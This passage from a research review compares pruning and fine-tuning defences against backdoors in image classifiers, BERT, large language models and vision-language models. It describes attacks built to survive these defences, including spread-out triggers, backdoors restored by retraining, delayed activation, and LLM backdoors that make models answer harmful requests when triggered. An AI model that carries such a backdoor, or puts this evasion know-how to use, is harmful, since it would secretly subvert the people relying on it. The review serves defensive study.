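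By this measure, most defences worked well against BadNets, but most worked poorly against Blend on all four datasets. Scores for most defences dropped markedly on Tiny ImageNet. Restoring the correct label on triggered images was also harder on datasets with more classes. A network that no longer predicts the target class can still predict any of nine other classes on CIFAR-10 and 199 on Tiny ImageNet.

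Dunnett and colleagues ran an even larger comparison of sixteen methods, none of them their own. They built 288 backdoored networks, one for each combination of eight attacks, three datasets, four architectures and three poisoning rates. They then repaired each network with two, ten or 100 clean images per class, using ten random selections of images each time. Across 122,236 experiments, most newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two seminal ones.

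*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* reports a smaller comparison that includes both families, covering 16 combinations of attack and dataset on PreAct ResNet-18. Most data-dependent methods used 2,500 clean images on CIFAR-10. By the paper's standard of success, Adversarial Neuron Pruning succeeded in ten cases, Fine-Pruning in eight, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning in seven and Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning in two. Two inventors of Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning worked on this paper, so its poor result is probably not due to unfamiliarity with the method. The paper's own data-free method succeeded in all 16 cases, but its inventors ran the test.

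The data-free family therefore has one method with mixed independent results and another whose strong results still need independent confirmation.

### How researchers test defences

The review by Abad and colleagues, who include all four researchers from the twelve-attack comparison, helps explain why original results often fail to carry over. Over 73% of the 183 defence papers used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used the full ImageNet. Papers typically tested one to five attacks, and none of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021. Only about 5% of papers reported running times.

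Many papers also omitted either attack success or clean accuracy. At AI conferences, about 65% of papers reported attack success and 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%.

Abad and colleagues also ran nearly 2,800 successful experiments, which took more than 170 days of computing time. They tested 16 defences, but none of the four pruning methods in the twelve-attack comparison. The two fine-tuning defences they tested, neural attention distillation and I-BAU, severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet. I-BAU did the same on CIFAR-100 even when there was no backdoor to remove, leaving average clean accuracy at 39.6%, so a defender who isn't sure that a network has a backdoor could badly damage a clean one by trying to repair it.

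### Does choosing a threshold use data in secret?

Someone still has to choose the settings for a data-free defence. Zheng and colleagues judged their cut-offs from curves of clean accuracy and attack success. Drawing those curves requires clean test images and the trigger, which is more than any data-dependent defence receives.

The method is still data-free for a defender who takes a cut-off that researchers chose on other networks and applies it unchanged, because the defender uses no data from their own network. Zheng and colleagues used one cut-off for all seven CIFAR-10 attacks, so they didn't tune it to each trigger. But they chose a separate value for each dataset, which a defender with an unfamiliar network couldn't do.

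The fairest test of a data-free method is therefore to run it on new networks with settings fixed in advance. The twelve-attack comparison came close to this, and mean attack success was 22.7%, compared with 2.8% in the original CIFAR-10 tests. Much of the difference is due to harder attacks. Without Narcissus and Adaptive-Blend, the mean would have been 7.5%, with BadNets contributing most of that.

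Data-dependent methods can benefit from hidden information too. Zheng and colleagues tuned the settings of the competing defences for best performance. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* gave Reconstructive Neuron Pruning a tenth as much clean data as the other methods, after finding that that method did poorly with the full amount. A real defender could notice a fall in accuracy and make the same change, but couldn't tell whether the change had helped remove the backdoor.

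Abad and colleagues avoided this problem by using every defence's default settings. They then measured how much the attack success rate after each defence varied between datasets, using the average distance from the mean. For example, rates of 5%, 10% and 90% on three datasets have a mean of 35% and give a score of about 37 points. Most defences varied considerably. Of the three with scores near zero, two reduced accuracy on ImageNet to almost nothing, and the third failed to run on it.

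A few dozen labelled clean images would let a defender detect when pruning has badly damaged a network. When *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* applied Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning to a WaNet network on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 64.0% to 25.9%, and the attack still succeeded 83.5% of the time. A defender without images could not have measured this drop, and so would not have known to keep the original weights or try a higher cut-off.

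## Do the results hold if the attacker expects pruning or the model is retrained?

Most of the attacks in these comparisons hide the trigger from people or the poisoned images from filters. Few try to hide the backdoor in the weights, so the results may overstate how well pruning works against an attacker who expects it. The tests also measure attack success immediately after the defence, although users often fine-tune a network again or use it to train another.

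### Backdoors spread over ordinary neurons

A backdoor changes a prediction only if the total response to the trigger is strong enough. That response can come from a few channels responding strongly or many responding slightly. A search for outlying weights finds only the strong channels. In the example of two 20-channel layers, pruning missed the same total excess once it was spread across four channels.

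An attacker who controls training can favour a backdoor that is spread across many neurons. They can also check whether a data-free defence would detect it, because data-free scores depend only on the weights. Data-dependent defences are harder to test against in advance, since the attacker doesn't know which clean images the defender will use. But these defences also look for neurons that differ from the rest, whether in activation, sensitivity or weight change, so a spread-out backdoor may evade them too.

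In the paper that compared the twelve older attacks, Xu and colleagues also introduced Grond, an attack built on this principle. Grond's training keeps individual channels from becoming prominent. Its trigger is a faint pattern with features of the target class, and the attacker adds it only to training images that already belong to that class. The table gives attack success (%) for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

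| Training data poisoned | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.0 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 85.2 | 87.9 |
| 1% | 93.5 | 96.3 | 91.5 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| 0.5% | 92.9 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Having clean data made little difference. At the 5% poisoning rate, clean accuracy stayed above 91% after every defence, so the network would have looked normal to a defender. Among the fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM, the best defence against the older attacks, still left attack success at 80.1%, and the other four left it above 93%.

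Grond's trigger resembles an adversarial example, so it might fool a network even without a backdoor. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues used the same trigger without the step that spreads the backdoor. FT-SAM then cut attack success on an InceptionNeXt network from 96.8% to 2.4%, whereas attack success after FT-SAM was still 92.0% when they included the step. The trigger alone was therefore not enough to survive FT-SAM. Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning failed on this network with or without the step, leaving attack success at 96.6% without it, so its failure there must have another cause.

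Adding the same step to older attacks helped BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adaptive-Blend survive Adversarial Neuron Pruning. It helped WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack much less. These three change the image only slightly, so they probably need some very sensitive channels.

The Grond paper reports these tests, which mostly used each defence's default settings. It also tests two defences adapted to the attack. One prunes the neurons that respond most to the trigger. The other adds random noise to the batch-normalisation parameters to counter the step that spreads the backdoor. The strongest noise reduced clean accuracy from 94.2% to 84.3%, while attack success rose to 99.7%.

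### Pruning guided by the true trigger

Pruning the neurons with the highest trigger-activated change requires the true trigger, so a real defender usually can't do it. Xu and colleagues found that it worked against all ten older attacks they tested, but with Grond it reduced clean accuracy because the neurons that responded to the trigger also served the clean task.

Pruning therefore needs only a better ranking of channels to work against the older attacks. With Grond, even a ranking based on information that no real defender has could not separate the backdoor from the clean task, because pruning deletes whole channels and each one contributes a little to both. The pruning-aware attack from 2018 also made the two tasks share neurons, but only a small group of them.

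The Grond result doesn't rule out that pruning some other set of channels would work. A ranking that also counted each channel's influence on later layers, as the measure from Tajalli and colleagues does, might do better. But a defender who had the trigger would have little reason to prune, because they could instead train the network on triggered images with correct labels, which can adjust shared neurons without deleting them.

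### Fine-tuning can bring a backdoor back

Iwahana and colleagues tried to approximate trigger-activated change from clean images. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s in the last hidden layer that would make the network assign every clean image to that class:

min over s of ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here x̂ᵢ is the image's activations in that layer, and wₖ is the final layer's weights for class k. A backdoor makes the target class easier to reach, so the shift for that class should be unusually short. In all six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, it was at least 2.35 standard deviations shorter than the average for all classes. The shortest shift in a clean network was 1.48 standard deviations below the average.

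The researchers then used the target class's shift to choose which neurons to prune, with a pruning ratio of 20%. In a further test, they fine-tuned the pruned networks on clean data for 50 epochs. The table gives attack success (%) on ResNet-18 networks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: pruned | CIFAR-10: then fine-tuned | GTSRB: pruned | GTSRB: then fine-tuned | Tiny ImageNet: pruned | Tiny ImageNet: then fine-tuned |
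|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 37.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Trojan | 69.9 | 97.9 | 45.7 | 99.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Blend | 43.6 | 41.6 | 56.1 | 81.1 | 32.6 | 0.1 |
| WaNet | 37.0 | 20.2 | 70.0 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Input-aware | 0.3 | 1.5 | 31.1 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LIRA | 87.6 | 26.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 68.4 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **46.0** | **47.9** | **35.0** | **58.7** | **16.8** | **0.2** |

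The most worrying case is BadNets on GTSRB. Pruning appeared to remove the backdoor, but fine-tuning restored it almost completely, even though the fine-tuning data contained no triggers. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.5% to 95.1%, so measuring it would not have revealed that the backdoor had returned.

Such a large jump is possible because attack success measures only how often the attack works, not how narrowly it fails. Suppose a model scores an image of a lorry 5 points higher for "lorry" than for "bird", and the trigger adds 10 points to "bird". If pruning removes 6 of those 10 points, "lorry" leads by 1 and the attack fails. If fine-tuning then restores 2 points, "bird" leads by 1 and the attack works again. When most images have similar margins, a small change in the weights can move attack success from near zero to near 100%.

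In 2018, *Fine-Pruning* found the opposite, that fine-tuning after pruning weakened the backdoors further. One likely reason for the difference is how much each defender pruned. The 2018 defender pruned until clean accuracy fell, by which point they had removed more than two-thirds of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. Pruning at a ratio of 20% may leave much more of the backdoor for fine-tuning to repair.

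The amount of pruning can't be the whole explanation, because the same 20% ratio gave excellent results on Tiny ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning optimises only for clean accuracy, so its effect on the backdoor is incidental and can either weaken or strengthen it. The pruned Tiny ImageNet networks averaged 58.4% clean accuracy, compared with 90.7% on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning may have had more errors to correct on Tiny ImageNet and so changed the weights more, which would fit BackdoorBench's findings on the label-consistent attack.

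Iwahana and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the network specifically to remove the backdoor. They added the target class's shift to each clean image's activations and trained the network to still give the correct label. Without any pruning, this left average attack success at 2.4% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Relearning from a few poisoned images

Later training data may also contain a few poisoned images. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether defences had really removed a backdoor by retraining each repaired network for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned. A network that had lost the backdoor should learn it no faster than one that never had it.

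The table gives average attack success (%) over four attacks, calculated from the individual results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate.

| Network | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real triggers with correct labels | 1.3 | 2.2 |

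After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, retraining with a single poisoned image raised Blend's success rate from 0.3% to 54.9%. The same retraining gave a success rate of 8.1% in the network that had never been backdoored, so the pruned networks were unlikely to be simply learning a new backdoor. Min and colleagues used few poisoned images because retraining with ten BadNets images would have implanted the backdoor in a clean network too.

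Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the only pruning method tested, did no worse than the fine-tuning defences. If anything, its result is too favourable, because the researchers chose its pruning threshold for low attack success and high clean accuracy. The test included no data-free pruning method, so the results don't show how one would perform.

To explain the rapid return, Min and colleagues blended the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

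W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The mixed network is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored one at t = 0. For most defences, attack success was back above 20% by the time the backdoored network made up somewhat more than half of the mix. For the network fine-tuned on real triggers, attack success stayed low until the backdoored share passed about 80%. The ordinary defences seem to stop as soon as attack success is low, at a point where a little training can easily restore the backdoor.

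The researchers' own defence, Path-Aware Minimization, is meant to move the network further from the backdoored one. It uses clean images and images with reconstructed triggers, all correctly labelled. At each step, it calculates the weight update at a point partway between the current weights and those of the backdoored network, then applies that update to the current weights. After retraining, average attack success was 4.6% on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, although the paper describes the average as below 4.5% on all three. Moving further from the backdoored network also lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

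### Altered and delayed triggers

An attacker often can't retrain the defender's network, but can still change the input. Min and colleagues trained a generator to add small changes to triggered images so that a repaired network responded as its retrained version would. Attack success rose by 66.1 percentage points on average. The changes had little effect on clean images or on a network without a backdoor, which suggests that they exploited what remained of the original backdoor. When the attacker prepared the changes against a different defence from the one used, attack success averaged 32.1%.

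Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, also looked for traces of the backdoor inside the repaired network. They select the channels with the largest trigger-activated change and measure how similarly two networks respond to poisoned inputs in those channels. For each layer, they compute

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

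where S is a network's similarity to the backdoored one. The average over all layers is 1 if the repaired network responds exactly like the backdoored network and 0 if it is only as similar as a clean one. It stayed well above zero for all the defences they examined, even when the original trigger no longer worked.

They then searched for one small change to the trigger that would work on many images. With access to the weights, this raised average attack success on CIFAR-10 after FT-SAM from 4.4% to 96.0%. The same search fooled clean CIFAR-10 networks 85.0% of the time, compared with 93.9% for repaired ones, so much of the effect there was ordinary vulnerability to adversarial changes. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the rates were 39.8% for clean networks and 71.0% for repaired ones. None of the six defences in these image-classification tests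 was a pruning method, so the study gives only indirect evidence about pruning.

*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a backdoor that stays inactive in a deployed network even when the trigger is present, then activates later without further action by the attacker. A defender who tested the network before it activates would measure low attack success even with the real trigger.

### Backdoors that survive copying

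Users may also train a new network, the student, to imitate an existing one. If they use clean images, ordinary backdoors usually disappear, because the student is never trained on the original network's responses to the trigger. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, trained ResNet-18 students to imitate ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. The BadNets, Blend, Refool and WaNet attacks succeeded at least 97.7% of the time in the original networks, but at most 0.8% in the students.

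Their own attack uses a pattern that already occurs in many clean images. The attacker changes the labels of training images that contain it, and later adds the pattern to other images to trigger the backdoor. The student then learns the same association from clean images. In the students, the attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time in a version that uses a small patch of the image, and 96.7% in one that uses the image's broad, low-frequency structure.

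Whether the backdoor survives in the student model depends on the student's training data. When Lee and colleagues used images from 50 ImageNet classes, including the target class, attack success was at least 94.7%. It fell to zero when they left out the target class.

Reusing natural patterns also weakens the assumption behind pruning dormant neurons, which is that clean images make little use of a backdoor's channels. The researchers took the eight channels that contributed most to each backdoor and measured how much clean images used them. The new attack's channels ranked around the 52nd and 56th percentiles of ordinary channels, while the four older attacks' channels ranked between the 1st and 22nd.

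They also tested three pruning defences on the original ResNet-50 networks. The table gives attack success (%) afterwards.

| Attack | Fine-Pruning | Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning | Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Blend | 99.5 | 87.9 | 99.1 |
| Refool | 48.5 | 87.2 | 98.4 |
| WaNet | 0.0 | 13.7 | 90.8 |
| Natural patch | 43.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
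| Natural low-frequency pattern | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

All three defences failed against the low-frequency version. Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning stopped the patch version, perhaps because detecting a small patch still requires a few very sensitive channels. However, Lee and colleagues report that clean accuracy rose from 73.1% to 78.4% after this pruning. Such a large gain would be surprising for a method that only deletes channels, so the result needs checking.

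The table also includes an independent test of Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing, the data-free method that succeeded in all 16 of the main tests in its original paper. Here it failed against every attack, including BadNets. The original tests used much smaller images, and a setting that works for them may not suit ImageNet, but a defender without data would have no way to find a better one.

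## Does pruning remove backdoors from transformers and large language models?

Most evidence on pruning comes from convolutional image classifiers. Large language models and many newer image models are transformers, which split their input into pieces called tokens and pass a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to these lists, one from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A defender can prune whole heads or single feed-forward neurons.

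### What changes for each pruning method

In many current language models, a feed-forward neuron computes

a = silu(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the token's list of numbers, g and u are weights, and silu(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth relative of ReLU. This makes dormant neurons harder to recognise. A ReLU neuron with an average output of zero never fires, but this neuron's output can have either sign. If it gives 3 on half the tokens and −3 on the rest, it also averages zero. A defender would need to average absolute values instead.

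Transformers usually rescale each token's activations using only that token's values, so they don't store the training statistics that the batch-normalisation test requires. A defender can still calculate the size of each neuron's weights and apply the cut-off on channel norms, but the score will lack the stored variances used in the original. Attention also multiplies parts of the input by one another, so the weights alone do not determine how much a layer can amplify a change in its input.

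A model that writes open-ended text has no target class, and the defender has no single measure of clean accuracy for deciding when to stop pruning. Clean data is also less informative, because no sample covers everything people use a language model for. Suppose a useful neuron fires on one prompt in 10,000. If the defender tests 500 random prompts, there is a 95% chance that the neuron never fires, and the defender would mistake it for an unused one.

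### Pruning attention heads

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that some heads in a backdoored BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, direct most of their attention to the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether such heads help cause the wrong answers by removing them from models known to have backdoors, and accuracy on poisoned inputs improved. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the errors, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't identify them by checking which heads attend to it.

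*Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning* (2024) introduced PURE, which prunes attention heads without knowing the trigger and also normalises the attention weights. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared PURE with six other pruning rules. Although its title refers to LLMs, the paper tested only BERT, whose standard version has 144 heads and about 110 million parameters. The task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

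Their gradient-based rule gives each head h the score

scoreₕ = Σ over batches of ‖∂L/∂Wₕ‖

where L is the loss on clean text and Wₕ is the head's key weights, which help determine which tokens it attends to. The defender fine-tunes the model on clean text, calculates the scores, and prunes the lowest-scoring heads in small steps. When validation accuracy falls below 85%, they restore the most important heads from the last step. They then remove the chosen heads from the original model and fine-tune it. Like Fine-Pruning, the rule assumes that clean inputs make little use of the parts that carry the backdoor.

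The other five rules work as follows:

- **Layer-wise pruning** removes the heads with the lowest variance, taking 20% of heads in early layers and up to 80% in later ones.
- **Structured sparsification** adds penalties on weight size to the gradient-based method.
- **Randomised pruning** removes heads at random to make several pruned models, which it combines.
- **Reinforcement learning** usually picks the head with the lowest variance, but sometimes tries a random one.
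- **Bayesian pruning** randomly switches off parts of the network and removes the heads with the least uncertainty.

None of these defences is data-free. Chapagain and colleagues describe head pruning in their introduction as working without clean data, but in their experiments they used 60,570 clean sentences for training and another 872 for validation.

They tested two attacks whose triggers aren't particular words. HiddenKiller rewrites a sentence with a rare grammatical structure, and StyleBkd rewrites it in a different style, such as biblical or poetic. The table gives the label flip rate, which is the percentage of negative sentences that the model labels positive, with clean accuracy in brackets.

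| Defence | HiddenKiller | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7 (91.9) | 35.4 (92.3) |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 33.4 (91.5) | 28.2 (91.3) |
| Maximum-entropy fine-tuning | 49.2 (91.4) | 29.8 (91.7) |
| PURE | 34.5 (91.6) | 29.5 (91.7) |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7 (91.6) | 30.3 (91.3) |
| Layer-wise pruning | 37.4 (92.6) | 33.0 (92.5) |
| Gradient-based, with sparsification | 33.6 (92.7) | 31.6 (91.0) |
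| Randomised pruning | 37.5 (92.4) | 32.3 (92.6) |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5 (92.7) | 28.1 (92.8) |
| Bayesian pruning | 37.4 (92.6) | 29.5 (92.6) |

The best pruning rule beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10.0 percentage points on HiddenKiller and 7.3 on StyleBkd. Raising the learning rate did almost as well, finishing only 1.6 and 0.1 points behind the best pruning results. Those gaps are smaller than the reported spread of the higher-learning-rate results, which was nearly four points. Gradient-based pruning was more consistent on HiddenKiller, with a spread of 0.9 points.

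Even the best defences left flip rates near 30%. Some of these errors may be unrelated to the backdoor, because rewriting a sentence can obscure its meaning. Chapagain and colleagues give no flip rate for a clean model, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor remained.

### Pruning neurons in language models

In an early test of dormant-neuron pruning on language models, *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) applied Fine-Pruning to its own backdoored models and found no level of pruning that repaired them well. Removing a few dormant neurons reduced clean accuracy but left the triggers working. Removing more neurons severely reduced both clean accuracy and the triggers' effectiveness.

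In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models that write open-ended text. They argue that a backdoor in such a model influences a whole sequence of words instead of one label, which makes the backdoor's neurons harder to find. They also argue that pruning rules built for classifiers or for speeding up models damage useful abilities too much.

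The researchers planted backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present, and used another language model to judge the answers. In preliminary tests on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B without any defence, the attacks succeeded between 18% and 70% of the time. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 66% of the time when the trigger came at the start of the prompt but 18% when it came at the end, although the researchers write that the trigger's position had little effect.

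Other trigger words also worked, which they take as evidence that the backdoor responds to more than one trigger. Planting the backdoor may instead have weakened the model's refusals in general. They also found that harmful prompts with a trigger produced internal activations similar to those of harmless prompts.

DeCNIP adds candidate tokens to harmful prompts and compares how the model behaves on these and on harmless prompts, to find tokens that act like triggers. It then prunes the neurons most closely tied to that behaviour. Across six open models, this reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, so a 60% success rate would fall below 3%. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks.

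DeCNIP altered only 0.1% of neurons, a far smaller share than Fine-Pruning had to remove from image classifiers. This is probably because DeCNIP searches for the trigger first, which lets the defender rank the neurons much better. But the search uses harmful requests, so it might miss other kinds of backdoor, such as one that adds a security flaw to ordinary code.

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, describes another approach, which plants new backdoors to locate an existing one. The defender trains several copies of a suspect model, each to respond to a different trigger, and compares them with control versions to find components that change in response to several triggers. The defender then suppresses these components in the suspect model and fine-tunes it on ordinary tasks. The method needs neither the original trigger nor a clean copy of the model,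 but it depends on the unknown backdoor using the same components as the planted ones.

Antipov also describes a defence for people who train a model on data they don't trust. They add several specialised blocks to the model, steer any backdoor into one of them, and switch that block off before using the model. Across four model families and three kinds of attack, the defence cut attack success from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests. Unlike ordinary pruning, it has to be in place before training.

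### Pruning models that take images

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested data-dependent and data-free pruning on models that answer questions about images. They adapted Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and the weights-only Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In the main tests, the backdoor was in the adapter, a small module that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use.

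The researchers subtracted the adapter's public pretrained weights from its backdoored weights and compared the resulting update with one from clean training. Most of the main directions in the two updates agreed, but a few in the backdoored update were nearly at right angles to every direction in the clean one. Removing these few directions from LLaVA cut attack success to about zero. Keeping only these directions also left attack success low, so the backdoor also relied on directions shared with the clean update.

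A backdoor direction can involve every neuron in a layer. If it is spread evenly across them, deleting 5% of the neurons removes about 5% of its energy, which is the sum of the squared weight changes along it. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning and all three pruning methods left at least 93% of the energy in the backdoor directions, while their own method, which removes the directions, left at most 17%.

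However, this measure can make pruning look worse than it is. Suppose a neuron's weight along a backdoor direction was 1 before the attack and 1.5 after it. The change is 0.5, so its energy is 0.25. Pruning sets the weight to 0, which makes the change −1 and quadruples the energy to 1, even though the neuron can no longer carry the backdoor. Attack success is a fairer test, and Yang and colleagues report that some attacks still worked after the existing defences.

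Their method needs the pretrained adapter and a small set of clean examples. The defender fine-tunes the adapter for 2 to 16 steps, which is enough to estimate the directions of a clean update. The method reduced attack success to nearly zero across six attacks. These results, like those of the method by Phan and colleagues that weakens the strongest components of each layer, suggest that single neurons may be the wrong unit to remove.

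LLaVA's image encoder is a vision transformer, but these comparisons tested backdoors in the adapter, so they are weak evidence about pruning vision transformers. Methods that learn a mask should be easier to adapt to a vision transformer that classifies images than to a language model, because the classifier has fixed classes and a measurable clean accuracy. This is an inference from how the methods work, not a measured result.

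### Would pruning remove a backdoor placed in dormant neurons?

In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft paper from November, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed that someone who can edit a language model's weights can place a backdoor in fewer than ten dormant neurons. They name Fine-Pruning as the most closely related defence but tested detection, not pruning. They write that the neurons' small effect on ordinary predictions makes them candidates for pruning, but doesn't establish whether a particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

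By the reasoning behind Fine-Pruning, pruning should remove a backdoor planted by editing neurons, because a defender who prunes the least active neurons first should reach the edited ones early. Fine-Pruning also stopped DFBA, which plants a backdoor in image classifiers by editing their weights directly.

But this prediction is doubtful because many other neurons may be just as inactive on the defender's prompts, including some that the model needs for rare tasks. The defender might have to remove many of these before reaching the few backdoor neurons. In the 2021 test, this kind of pruning damaged a language model before it removed the backdoor, although that backdoor came from training and may have involved more neurons. An attacker who expects pruning could also choose slightly more active neurons.

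Weight-based scores might find the edited neurons without any prompts. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that uses only the model's weights, with no clean copy for comparison. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 unedited ones. One score based only on the size of a neuron's weights flagged 29 of the edited models but also 14 of the unedited ones, so a simple cut-off on weight norms would probably be unreliable. All the edited models were versions of three base models, and the detector may do worse on other kinds of edit.

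Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, says that comparing a model with its original weights is more dependable (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a similar comparison to find the neurons behind backdoors in fine-tuned models. A defender who trusts the original and needs nothing from the altered version can use the original. Pruning would be more useful when the altered version also contains fine-tuning that the defender wants to keep.

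The Microsoft attack worked on models with 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters, while the language models named in the pruning tests above have between about 110 million and 8 billion. Any claim about how well pruning would work on the largest current models is therefore an extrapolation.
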